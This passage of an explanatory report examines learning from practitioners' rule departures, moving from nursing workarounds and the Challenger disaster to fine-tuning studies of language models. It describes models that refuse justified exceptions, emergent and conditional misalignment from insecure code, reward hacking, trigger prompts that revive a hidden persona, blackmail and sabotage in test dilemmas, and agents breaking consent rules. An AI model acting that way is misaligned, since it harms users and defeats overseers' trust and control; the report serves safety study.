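Other studies describe departures from the rules in detail without estimating how often they help. In hospitals with barcode systems, a nurse is supposed to scan the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose. *Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and Telles, 2008) combined direct observation, interviews, a hospital's own analysis of possible failures and logs of nurses' overrides. The researchers analyzed nearly 308,000 administrations of medicine and identified 31 causes of workarounds, according to *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety* in Today's Hospitalist.

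Some of those causes left nurses little choice, such as a missing or unreadable barcode, a failing battery or an unreliable wireless connection. If a patient needs medicine and the scanner doesn't work, giving the medicine without a scan can be justified. But nurses also attached copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts or supply cabinets because scanning those was faster than scanning wristbands. This defeats the purpose of the scan, which is to confirm the patient's identity.

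Override logs alone could badly mislead a learner. They would record a breach when a nurse justifiably skips a scan because the scanner is dead, but a normal scan when a nurse takes the dangerous shortcut of scanning a copied barcode. Koppel and colleagues could recognize both because they watched the nurses and talked to them. But their list of causes doesn't compare the nurses' choices with what compliance would have achieved, so it cannot show how often the nurses were right.

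### Private information or gradual drift?

The two main arguments for expert discretion are that practitioners see facts the rule ignores and that rules can be outdated or rest on evidence from simpler cases. The stroke guideline illustrates both problems. It gives no explicit guidance on bleeding, and randomized trials usually exclude higher-risk patients, although a fifth of the people on Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for older people, have five or more chronic conditions. However, extra information helps only practitioners who use it well. *Improving Clinical Guidelines and Decisions under Uncertainty*, by the economist Charles Manski, attributes doctors' limited ability to predict outcomes partly to imperfect judgment and partly to questionable methods in the research behind guidelines.

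The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the classic account of how expert judgment can go wrong collectively. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. The design allowed for no damage to the rubber rings meant to seal the joint, but engineers had been finding damage after some flights since 1981. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes how they analyzed each new instance, judged the risk acceptable and treated that level of damage as normal when they assessed the next one. She called this the normalization of deviance.

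Vaughan found that NASA's managers mostly followed the agency's procedures for reviewing risks rather than recklessly breaking rules, but the standard they applied moved steadily further from the original design. A learner trained on their decisions before the Challenger accident would see experienced people approving launches through the proper channels, with good results every time. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that record was still compatible with a risk of losing the crew as high as 12% per flight.

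The presidential commission that investigated the accident also found that a similar comparison was missing. Before the launch, managers had compared temperature with ring damage only among the flights that had damage, and saw no clear pattern. A pattern appeared when the commission added the undamaged flights. Rings were damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above. Challenger launched in much colder weather than any of them. A dataset that contains only departures, or only bad outcomes, can hide the condition that makes a departure dangerous.

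Private information and drift can look the same in a single batch of records, because in both cases experts often break the rule and nothing terrible happens. Records from several years may help distinguish them. If drivers cross at 90% of stopped vans every year and almost never elsewhere, they are responding to conditions on the road. If crossings on clear roads rise from 0.5% to 5% over a decade while the road stays the same, drift is the more likely explanation. But the rate can also rise because practitioners have learned something new, so the designer still has to find the cause.

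### What predicts a good departure

Skill seems to help, but only within limits. In *Understanding Doctor Decision Making* (2020), Currie and MacLeod found that among skilled doctors treating adults for depression, using a wider range of drugs predicted better patient outcomes, except when the doctors' choices violated professional guidelines, which already allow a lot of freedom. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the successful judges used relevant private information more and overreacted less to striking events.

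People may also judge better when to break a rule if someone prompts them to think. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate an algorithm's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Demonstrations from such a setting might contain better departures from the rules than records of routine work. The shuttle engineers had years of experience, so long experience doesn't offer similar assurance.

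The type of case may be the most useful clue to whether a departure is right, because a learner can often observe it. Merchants did best on growing products, grey-area prescribing involved drugs that professional guidelines supported but the FDA had not approved for the purpose, and physicians' departures look best if warfarin is most dangerous for patients whom the trials left out. In all three, the rule or tool had little evidence about those cases. Red-flag prescribing, by contrast, goes against the professional guidelines too. A designer could give more weight to departures where the rule is based on little evidence, and less where the rule's writers considered the practice and advised against it. This is a hypothesis, because none of these studies trained a learner that way.

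It is hard to identify the best practitioners. Methods such as ILEED, which estimates each demonstrator's skill from the demonstrations alone, may underrate the few judges who override an algorithm well, because their choices differ from everyone else's. Judging them by outcomes instead brings back the problem of the missing comparison and adds the problem of luck. Suppose 100 judges each make 20 overrides, and each override has an even chance of being better than the algorithm's choice. About 13 of the judges will still be right at least 13 times by luck, a success rate of 65% or more. A designer therefore needs to check the judges' records on new cases before training a system on them.

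## Whether a learned departure stays within its context

Even if practitioners are mostly right to break a rule, a system trained on their records may also break it where nothing justifies doing so, or start breaking other rules. The most direct evidence comes from experiments with language models in which researchers keep the rule-breaking output the same and change only whether there is a legitimate reason for it. The researchers deliberately wrote or generated bad examples for these experiments, so none of the examples records a skilled practitioner at work.

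### The same code with and without a reason

Betley and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2025. Evans, a co-author, describes the design in his talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on examples in which a novice asks for simple Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. On questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" covers answers that are harmful, deceptive or hostile to people. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that about 20% of answers were misaligned, and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

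Training on secure code had no such effect. In the original tests, training on the same insecure code also had no such effect when the user had asked for it, for example to show students on a secure-coding course. Here the insecure code is the departure and the course is the context that justifies it, which is available to the learner because it is in the prompt.

Evans's explanation is that an aligned assistant would rarely write such code unasked, whereas a malicious one might do so often, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of the argument. Let $M$ stand for a malicious assistant, $B$ for a benign one and $x$ for a flawed answer:

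$$\frac{P(M \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid M)}{P(x \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(M)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose a malicious assistant would put a flaw in half of its answers to ordinary requests, and a benign one would do so by accident in 1%. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the user has asked for flawed code for a class, both assistants would supply it equally often, so the odds don't change. Fine-tuning doesn't calculate these odds, but the same logic applies to the driver at the van. The driver's crossing looks careless only if the log omits the van.

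This doesn't explain why the misconduct spread beyond code, because a model that was malicious only when writing code would have fitted the data just as well. Evans suggests that nothing in the data counted against general malice, since every example was consistent with it and none showed the assistant behaving well.

The stated reason also had less effect than the original comparison suggested. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on the teaching version wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the unrequested version. The teaching context prevented hostile answers on other subjects, but it did not limit the insecure code to teaching requests. One likely cause is that the teaching data included no ordinary requests with secure answers. Similarly, if a driving log were cut down to the 50 approaches with a van, a clone trained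 on it would learn to cross 90% of the time and would have no example of a clear road.

### Classroom wording without a class

Dubiński and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, later corrected the finding about the teaching data. They fine-tuned seven copies of GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the teaching version and asked each copy the eight standard test questions. As before, almost none of the answers were misaligned. The researchers then opened each question with a line about preparing materials for a class and closed it with a note that the purpose was legitimate. With these additions, 7.1% of answers were misaligned on average, and the rate was much higher for some questions. In one example, a model answered a question about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to questions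 with the same additions.

The wrapper also stated that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. The prompt therefore kept the wording of the training examples but not the reason that had justified the insecure code, and the questions did not ask for code. Tan and colleagues had already seen a little misalignment from such models when the prompt mentioned teaching a class on cybersecurity.

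The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time with the classroom wrapper and 0.4% with a coding template. The two models had the same training data, so how far a departure spreads evidently depends on the model as well as the demonstrations.

Dubiński and colleagues call misconduct that appears only with such cues conditional misalignment. The driving clone behaved similarly when it crossed in the morning because vans happened to stop then. Unlike the clone's data, the language model's data included the real reason, but the model still responded partly to the cues that accompanied it.

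### Diluting the bad examples

Records of real work consist mostly of routine compliance, so a mixture is closer to them than a dataset of pure departures. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the unrequested insecure code with ordinary helpful chat in various proportions. They tested the models on the plain questions and again with an instruction to format the answer as a string of Python code:

| Model | Insecure code in the data | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, coding-style prompt |
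|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the plain questions, even the GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code showed almost no misalignment. Under the coding-style prompt, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% made little difference to GPT-4o's misalignment. The harmless examples were all chat, which may be why they improved the model's behavior in chat but had much less effect on prompts that resembled code. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data, the same share as crossings in the driving log.

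In another experiment, the harmless examples were of the same kind as the harmful ones. The researchers generated recipes in which fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. But when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, as were 4.3% of answers to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry. The misalignment still depended on a fishing or maritime context, but it had spread beyond recipes. A driver-assistance system that failed in the same way might break rules only near stopped vans, but it might speed or run red lights there as well as cross the line.

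Adding harmless data afterwards worked better. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone, training it on 10,000 examples of good chat reduced misaligned answers under the coding-style prompt to 0.41%. That rate is low, though still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

Broad misconduct may also result partly from training for too long. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, so stopping early can avoid much of the damage. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions the researchers could not inspect, lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. Either method would help a designer who wants only the departure, but a model that has mastered writing insecure code still writes it even when no one has a reason to want it.

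### Making the conduct expected

Inoculation prompting applies the teaching comparison to fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the researcher adds to the training examples an instruction that requests the unwanted behavior, then removes the instruction when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues first tried this on harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, under the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered in English but often still used capitals, so it had learned one trait without the other.

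They then tested the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", almost eliminated the broad misconduct in all three.

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, so the model has less to learn from them. The arithmetic of training supports this. If the model gives the recorded output $y$ a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and its slope with respect to the model's raw score $z_y$ for that output is

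$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p)$$

If an instruction raises $p$ from 1% to 90%, the push toward that output falls from 0.99 to 0.10. Training then puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general, because the instruction already makes the output likely.

Two further results fit this account. In Tan and colleagues' insecure-code tests, an instruction that described the flaws worked, while a similar one that omitted them did not. In a parallel study, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that instructions that drew more of the unwanted conduct from the original model generally prevented it better after training, though the relationship was noisy. They also note that the designer has to know the unwanted conduct in advance, that the method sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful requests, and that longer training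 sometimes weakened the benefit.

An instruction seems to confine only the behaviour it describes. Tan and colleagues' models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, perhaps because it mentioned malice but not code. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the added instruction concerned passing the test. Two small models exploited a loophole in that test almost every time during training, and almost never once the researchers removed the instruction. A designer who wants to confine crossings to vans would therefore probably have to state the reason for crossing, rather than note generally that the driver is experienced.

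### Permission to cheat in Anthropic's training

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used inoculation prompting in production. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied it there in 2025 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solutions that pass a test. Their models learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the test to get the reward without doing the task, and then became misaligned more broadly. Dubiński and colleagues report that telling the models during training that such hacks were acceptable cut the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%.

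Ordinary safety training had been less successful. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that appeared aligned in chat after training on human feedback but was still misaligned when programming. Up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests in which the model acted on its own over several steps.

Outside replications have produced conflicting results. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a Llama model on coding problems with deliberately faulty tests. When the prompt described hacking as acceptable, the models that learned to hack scored about as well on alignment as models that never learned to hack. But Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit from such a prompt in the models they tested.

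Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission earlier, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. In interviews, the model then gave answers that approved of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had seen neither the documents nor the permission. A model's ability to explain why a departure is acceptable is therefore poor evidence that the departure will stay within its context.

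### What brings the conduct back

After inoculation, restoring the instruction can still bring out the conduct, and sometimes a quite different prompt can too. Tan and colleagues were surprised to find that "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in models inoculated on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model.

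Their most extreme case used 90 examples in which the assistant's answers matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, mixed with 3,000 harmless ones. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the prompt used those examples' distinctive format. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With the instruction removed, seven of them gave that name in at most 1% of answers. Restoring it raised the rate to nearly 100%, and the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also produced the name at substantial rates. A differently worded inoculation prompt confined the persona more tightly, and only close variants of that prompt revived it.

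These experiments used answers that the model had not written, whereas in Anthropic's setting the model learns from its own attempts, which include written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested the two differences separately, with models that learned to answer trivia questions wrongly. When the training instruction was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers (on-policy data), compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. After on-policy training, harmless and opposite instructions no longer triggered misaligned answers. The benefit also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B.

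For the test of reasoning, Qwen3-32B wrote the wrong answers and DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on them:

| Training answers | Misaligned answers with the training instruction present |
|---|---|
| Written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| Written with reasoning, which the researchers then removed | 6.3% |
| Written with reasoning, which the researchers kept | 3.1% |

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning acts as a longer inoculation, because it explains that the user wants a wrong answer. But most of the drop occurred even with the reasoning removed, so its content can account directly for only the last three points of the drop. The traces also came from a model that was following an instruction, so they differ from people's explanations of their own exceptions.

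### Showing the model where the reason is absent

The teaching data never showed the model an ordinary request with a secure answer. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding such contrasts. Most of their examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, and 5% showed only the wanted trait. They kept the inoculation prompt on the mixed examples, gave the clean ones various other prompts, and repeated the clean ones until they made up a quarter of the training. When prompts did not request the unwanted trait, it appeared less often than after ordinary inoculation in all six setups. Broad misalignment also fell in the three setups involving harmful advice.

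Mistakenly putting bad examples among the clean ones clearly increased the leakage, while the opposite mistake hardly affected it. If this holds for practitioners' logs, a designer who is unsure whether an action was a departure should lean toward marking it as one, because treating a shortcut as routine would do more harm than treating a routine action as a departure.

A driving log already contains 945 approaches on which drivers kept to their lane because nothing blocked it, which is an advantage over the teaching data. However, the contrast shows a learner only that something separates these approaches from those on which drivers left their lane. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure answers whose prompts contained a meaningless string of characters and 6,000 secure answers whose prompts did not. The model became misaligned only when the string was present. It could learn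 to depend on the string as well as on a real reason, because the string perfectly separated the two sets of examples.

### Reason or wording?

Some of the benefit of a stated reason may come from the mere presence of a fixed phrase. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) repeated seven earlier setups and added prompts unrelated to the conduct, such as a fact about Venus. In the insecure-code setup, one irrelevant prompt also significantly reduced emergent misalignment, and rewording the inoculation prompt across examples removed its benefit. Each of their data points comes from a single training run, and Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant changes had a much smaller effect than real inoculation. Still, a phrase that appears in every training example and in no test can make a model look better than it is.

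The teaching data are less open to this criticism because the requests varied in wording and purpose. No single phrase could have kept misconduct out of the plain answers, which is some evidence that the legitimate purpose itself mattered. Yet misconduct returned with the classroom wrapper, even though the wrapper explicitly ruled out intentional errors. A stated reason thus narrows the situations in which the conduct appears, but the model may learn to respond to the way people usually express that reason.

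A prompt's wording is only an approximate guide to whether it will revive suppressed conduct. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compared two predictors. One was how similar the prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt. The other was how similar the model's internal state, just before it answered, was to its state on the training examples. For misalignment in a small Qwen model, the rank correlation with the conduct was 0.67 for text and 0.89 for internal states. For a habit of writing in capitals, it was −0.24 and 0.90. These correlations do not prove that the internal state causes the conduct, but they suggest why prompts that look harmless to a person can act as triggers, and where testers could look for more.

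Behavior tied to a cue with no prior meaning can also appear outside its intended context. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token and used documents to teach a model that unsafe conduct belonged only in the mode the token named. After training on risky advice in that mode, the model gave such advice 21% of the time outside it, compared with 49% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. Ordinary inoculation did better, and prompts that resembled the training prompts still increased misconduct when the token was absent.

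As with the clone that relied on the time of day, testers have to vary the reason for a departure separately from its usual signs. Suppose the driving log includes radio messages, and a dispatcher announced "obstruction ahead" before each of the 50 vans. A learner could cross at the right times by responding to either the vans, which are the reason to cross, or the messages. Testers would need to put a van on the road without a message and send a message when the road is clear. A learner that responds to the vans would cross only in the first case, and one that responds to the messages would cross only in the second.

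## Whether recorded reasons help the learner

Drivers can report facts that a log omits, such as a van blocking the lane. Suppose every driver who crosses the solid line writes a short note afterwards, and 45 of the 50 notes mention a van. A learner could then separate those crossings from the other 5, and the designer would know that future logs need to record vans and future cars need to detect them. But if only the drivers who cross write notes, the learner gets no notes from the 5 drivers who waited behind a van. It might conclude that drivers cross whenever a van blocks the lane, and would miss whatever made some of them wait, such as oncoming traffic. It helps to ask people for their reasons when they follow the rule as well as when they break it.

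In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) collected reasons for both kinds of decision and trained language models on them.

### A torn shirt and a bag of flour

In December 2024, the researchers gave 303 people in the United States ten short scenarios. Each described a policy and a case that broke it, at one of six levels of severity. Participants said whether they would make an exception and explained why. In one scenario, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Of the participants who saw this case, 72.7% would process the return. In another, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has set a limit of $10, but the cheapest bag costs $10.01. Of those who saw this case, 92.3% would buy it. Answers also varied with severity. Most participants would deliver a pizza 0.01 miles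 beyond a store's ten-mile limit, but 90.6% refused to go 15 miles beyond it.

Thirteen models from four companies answered the same questions and refused to make an exception far more often than people did. People were significantly more willing to make one than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

Prompting the models to reason more did little to change this. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it still refused to buy the flour, on the grounds that the extra cent might upset the friend. Step-by-step moral reasoning only slightly reduced the average difference between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rates and people's, from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6.

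### Labels against explanations

That difference is the study's main measure of success. If $r_k$ is the refusal rate in combination $k$, and $K$ is the number of combinations tested, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|r_k^{\text{model}} - r_k^{\text{people}}\right|$$

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on one scenario at a time. They trained some versions only on the participants' yes-or-no answers (labels), and others on the answers followed by the explanations.

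| Average gap from people, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Labels | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations, tested on new scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Training on explanations worked better than training on labels for GPT-4o and slightly worse for Gemini. The Gemini comparison is fairer because both kinds of training used all 303 responses to each of the ten scenarios. GPT-4o received 303 labels per scenario but only 50 explanations, and OpenAI's platform rejected many of the datasets, so its label results cover four scenarios and its explanation results five. Having fewer examples should have made the explanations less effective, which makes their better result more impressive, but they also contained more text. At about 18 words each, 50 explanations total some 900 words, compared with 303 one-word labels.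 The paper's abstract calls explanations critical for alignment, but only the GPT-4o results support that.

The models trained on explanations also came closer to people on scenarios they had not seen. Greater leniency alone does not explain this, because when the researchers tried all 720 ways of matching the models' refusal rates to people's across severity levels, the correct order fitted better than practically all the others. Oddly, Gemini matched people better on new scenarios than on the ones it had trained on. Averaging may partly explain this. Nine fine-tuned models answered each new scenario, and if the researchers pooled their refusal rates before comparing them with people's, errors in opposite directions would have canceled out. The transfer figures also cover only models trained on explanations, so they do not show that labels transfer less well.

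The gap measures agreement with people, not whether a decision is right. More than a quarter of participants refused the torn shirt, so a model that always accepted it would be 27 points away from them, even if that is the better policy. The measure also ignores the direction of an error. On the road with the solid line, a car that treats the drivers' crossings as noise and never crosses has an average gap of about 45 points from them. A clone that has acquired a bias and crosses on 5% of all approaches has about the same gap.

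Differences in temperature may have exaggerated the improvement. The original models mostly ran at temperature zero, which nearly always produces the same answer each time, while the fine-tuned models sampled their answers. A model that always answers no cannot reproduce the split in a divided group of people. However, the fine-tuned models were still more lenient than the originals at temperature zero, so temperature does not explain the whole change.

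The participants were lay people, as in the study of cutting in line, and typically spent about a minute on each case. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow policy more closely. The cases were hypothetical, and participants had to answer yes or no immediately, whereas a real assistant could ask the friend whether an extra cent was all right.

### What an explanation adds to a label

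In these training examples the answer came before the explanation, so a model trained on them gives its answer before it writes any reason. The explanations can therefore improve the answer only through what the model learned from them in training.

*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian et al., 2025) tested the same order on Chinese-language tasks such as identifying a writer's stance. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 88.5 after training on labels alone and 84.4 after training on labels followed by explanations. The researchers attribute the drop to the usual loss, which averages over every word, so a long explanation outweighs the label. The same imbalance might also help explain why Gemini did better with labels, since yes or no is only one word in a response of about 18. When the researchers computed separate losses for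 labels and explanations, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose to 88.8. Separate losses helped more on unfamiliar tasks, especially in small models. The smallest model's score on unfamiliar reading-comprehension tasks rose from 28.2 with labels alone to 39.4 with separate losses.

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, found that explanations helped a model learn to rate the quality of conversations in all 18 of their tests. When they replaced the explanations with random words drawn from them, ratings of naturalness still improved by roughly a third as much as with real explanations. The extra text may make it harder for a model to overfit the labels, regardless of its content. An experiment on practitioners' reasons would therefore need a comparison group trained on scrambled reasons, or on reasons taken from other cases.

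### Reasons for behaving well

Anthropic has tested the effect of reasons on a larger scale. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses using an instruction that encouraged the assistant to think about its obligations, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant also behaved well in these responses, but it explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on this second dataset cut the rate to about 3%.

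In a different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the original kind of dilemma, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate of misconduct was 19%.

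This is stronger evidence for training on reasons than the shirt and flour study, because training on good conduct alone had achieved so little. But a model wrote the reasons, and they mostly supported restraint. The most effective instruction was to stay within established rules, argue openly against unjust ones, and leave the final decision to people. A practitioner's reason for a justified departure supports breaking a rule instead. Reasons might teach a model when to depart as effectively as they taught it to hold back, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test that. The nearest evidence is that giving a classroom purpose in the requests prevented most of the wider misconduct caused by training on insecure code, but this concerns the reasons for a request, not those of the person acting.

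### A prompt in place of training

Designers can also describe how to reason about exceptions without collecting anyone's reasons. Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, wrote a prompt that takes a model through four steps:

1. Separate the user's goal from the stated rule.
2. Classify the rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline.
3. Compare the harm from following the rule with the harm from breaking it.
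4. Decide, and justify the decision.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4o refused to buy a $1,501.50 laptop on a $1,500 budget. With Khan's prompt, it classed the budget as a soft guideline and bought the laptop. Over 20 scenarios, its answers matched the ones Khan had chosen in advance 95% of the time with Khan's prompt, 80% with the plain prompt, and 75% when it was told to think step by step.

The improvement over the plain prompt amounts to three scenarios. In the only case counted as a failure, the model refused to disable a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance, which Khan himself considers desirable caution. That case also suggests why the prompt may be less useful for skilled practitioners. The prompt treats rules that protect safety or have legal force as hard constraints. The rule against crossing a solid center line does both, so a car that followed the prompt would probably wait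 behind the van.

### Are newer models still rigid?

The models in the shirt and flour study are now old, and later studies have used different tests. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to help users get around rules. When the user had a compelling reason to break a valid rule, such as an emergency, the models helped only 22.7% of the time. They helped 4.2% of the time when the rule deserved obedience, so the reason made some difference. In more than half of their refusals involving rules that did not deserve obedience in that case, the models discussed what might justify breaking the rule. That share may be too high, because the grading model tended to flag such discussion where human reviewers did not. Still, models can evidently recognize a reason to break a rule without acting on it.

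In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) compared 22 models on moral dilemmas and found that newer releases from most companies followed moral rules more closely. Adding context, such as making the person in danger a family member, typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. This effect was weaker in newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

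Other tests found models too willing to break rules. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models chose suppliers under a regulation that required certified vendors, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt only stated the requirement. When the prompt also mentioned a small fine that was unlikely to be enforced, the model complied only 34% of the time and otherwise took the shortcut of choosing a cheaper vendor. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that arrange medical care, the agents read the consent rules in 76% of runs but still often broke them, for example by scheduling care without the patient's permission.

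Three of the twelve task templates in *DelegationBench* (2026) caused most of the models' apparent overcaution, because their policy prompts left out the text of the message to be sent. Across all twelve templates, models were right 99.7% of the time when a standing policy required them to ask before acting, but only 73.5% of the time when it let them act. Without those three, the figures were 97.3% and 95.3%.

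Recorded decisions can also sway recent models when no reasons come with them. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash borderline requests for refunds and similar claims, each with three closely similar past cases. When they changed only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve", approval rates rose by roughly 30 to 55 points. In one example, DeepSeek never approved a refund for a game when the past cases were marked "deny", but approved it in all six tries when they were marked "approve". It did so even though the policy's rules called for denying all three past cases. The models read these precedents in a prompt rather than training on them, but the result suggests that a file of unexplained exceptions could spread bad ones as easily as good ones.

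None of these studies repeats the shirt and flour questions, so they cannot show whether the original gap has closed. They do show that recent models are not uniformly rigid. The same model may refuse a justified exception and accept a poor excuse, so making models generally more lenient would not solve the problem.

### Can practitioners report their own reasons?

Training on reasons assumes that people can give them accurately. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson challenged this assumption in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about position, nearly all denied that it had mattered. The study shows that sincere explanations can be wrong, but the shoppers were not experts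 and the stockings did not differ, so it does not establish how often a pilot's or a nurse's explanations are wrong.

Experts may also act on cues that they cannot immediately name. In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house shortly before the floor collapsed. The lieutenant credited a sixth sense, but when Klein questioned him, he recalled that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire. This was because the main fire was in the basement below. A learner could use heat and noise as cues, but not a "sixth sense". However, the lieutenant knew about the basement by the time of the interview, which may have shaped what he remembered.

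The timing and wording of the question therefore matter. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to during a task or just after it, but that asking them why they did something invites them to guess. A designer would do better to ask a driver "What did you see before you crossed?" than "Why did you cross?" Even a prompt report can be incomplete. The first officer on the Hudson flight, for example, could not say whether he had waited the full 30 seconds for the right engine.

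Practitioners also have a motive to make their departures look better than they were. A driver who cut a bend may claim that something was in the road, and a learner that treated the note as accurate would classify a shortcut as a justified departure. The designer can check such claims against camera footage where it exists.

An inaccurate account of a driver's thinking can still be useful, because the learner needs to know which facts make breaking the rule right, even if those facts didn't motivate the driver. A driver who crossed out of impatience and later mentioned the van has misreported the motive but correctly identified what justified crossing. The designer can test whether the van justifies crossing without knowing the driver's motive, by checking whether other experts cross when a van is there and whether they approve of crossing when someone describes the scene to them.

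## Self-driving cars trained on people who bend traffic rules

Driving is a good test of these ideas because companies already train cars on recordings of human drivers, the rules are public, and regulators collect reports of cars that break them. But most people in the recordings are ordinary motorists, so their rule-breaking probably includes far more shortcuts than an airline captain's would.

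### How closely drivers keep to two rules

Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules*, measured how far drivers bend two rules. They used a public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, with more than 100,000 recordings of traffic in six US cities, each 20 seconds long. Every driver received a score between 0 and 1 for each rule. For the speed limit, the score was

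$$\min\left(1, \frac{\text{speed limit}}{\text{speed}}\right)$$

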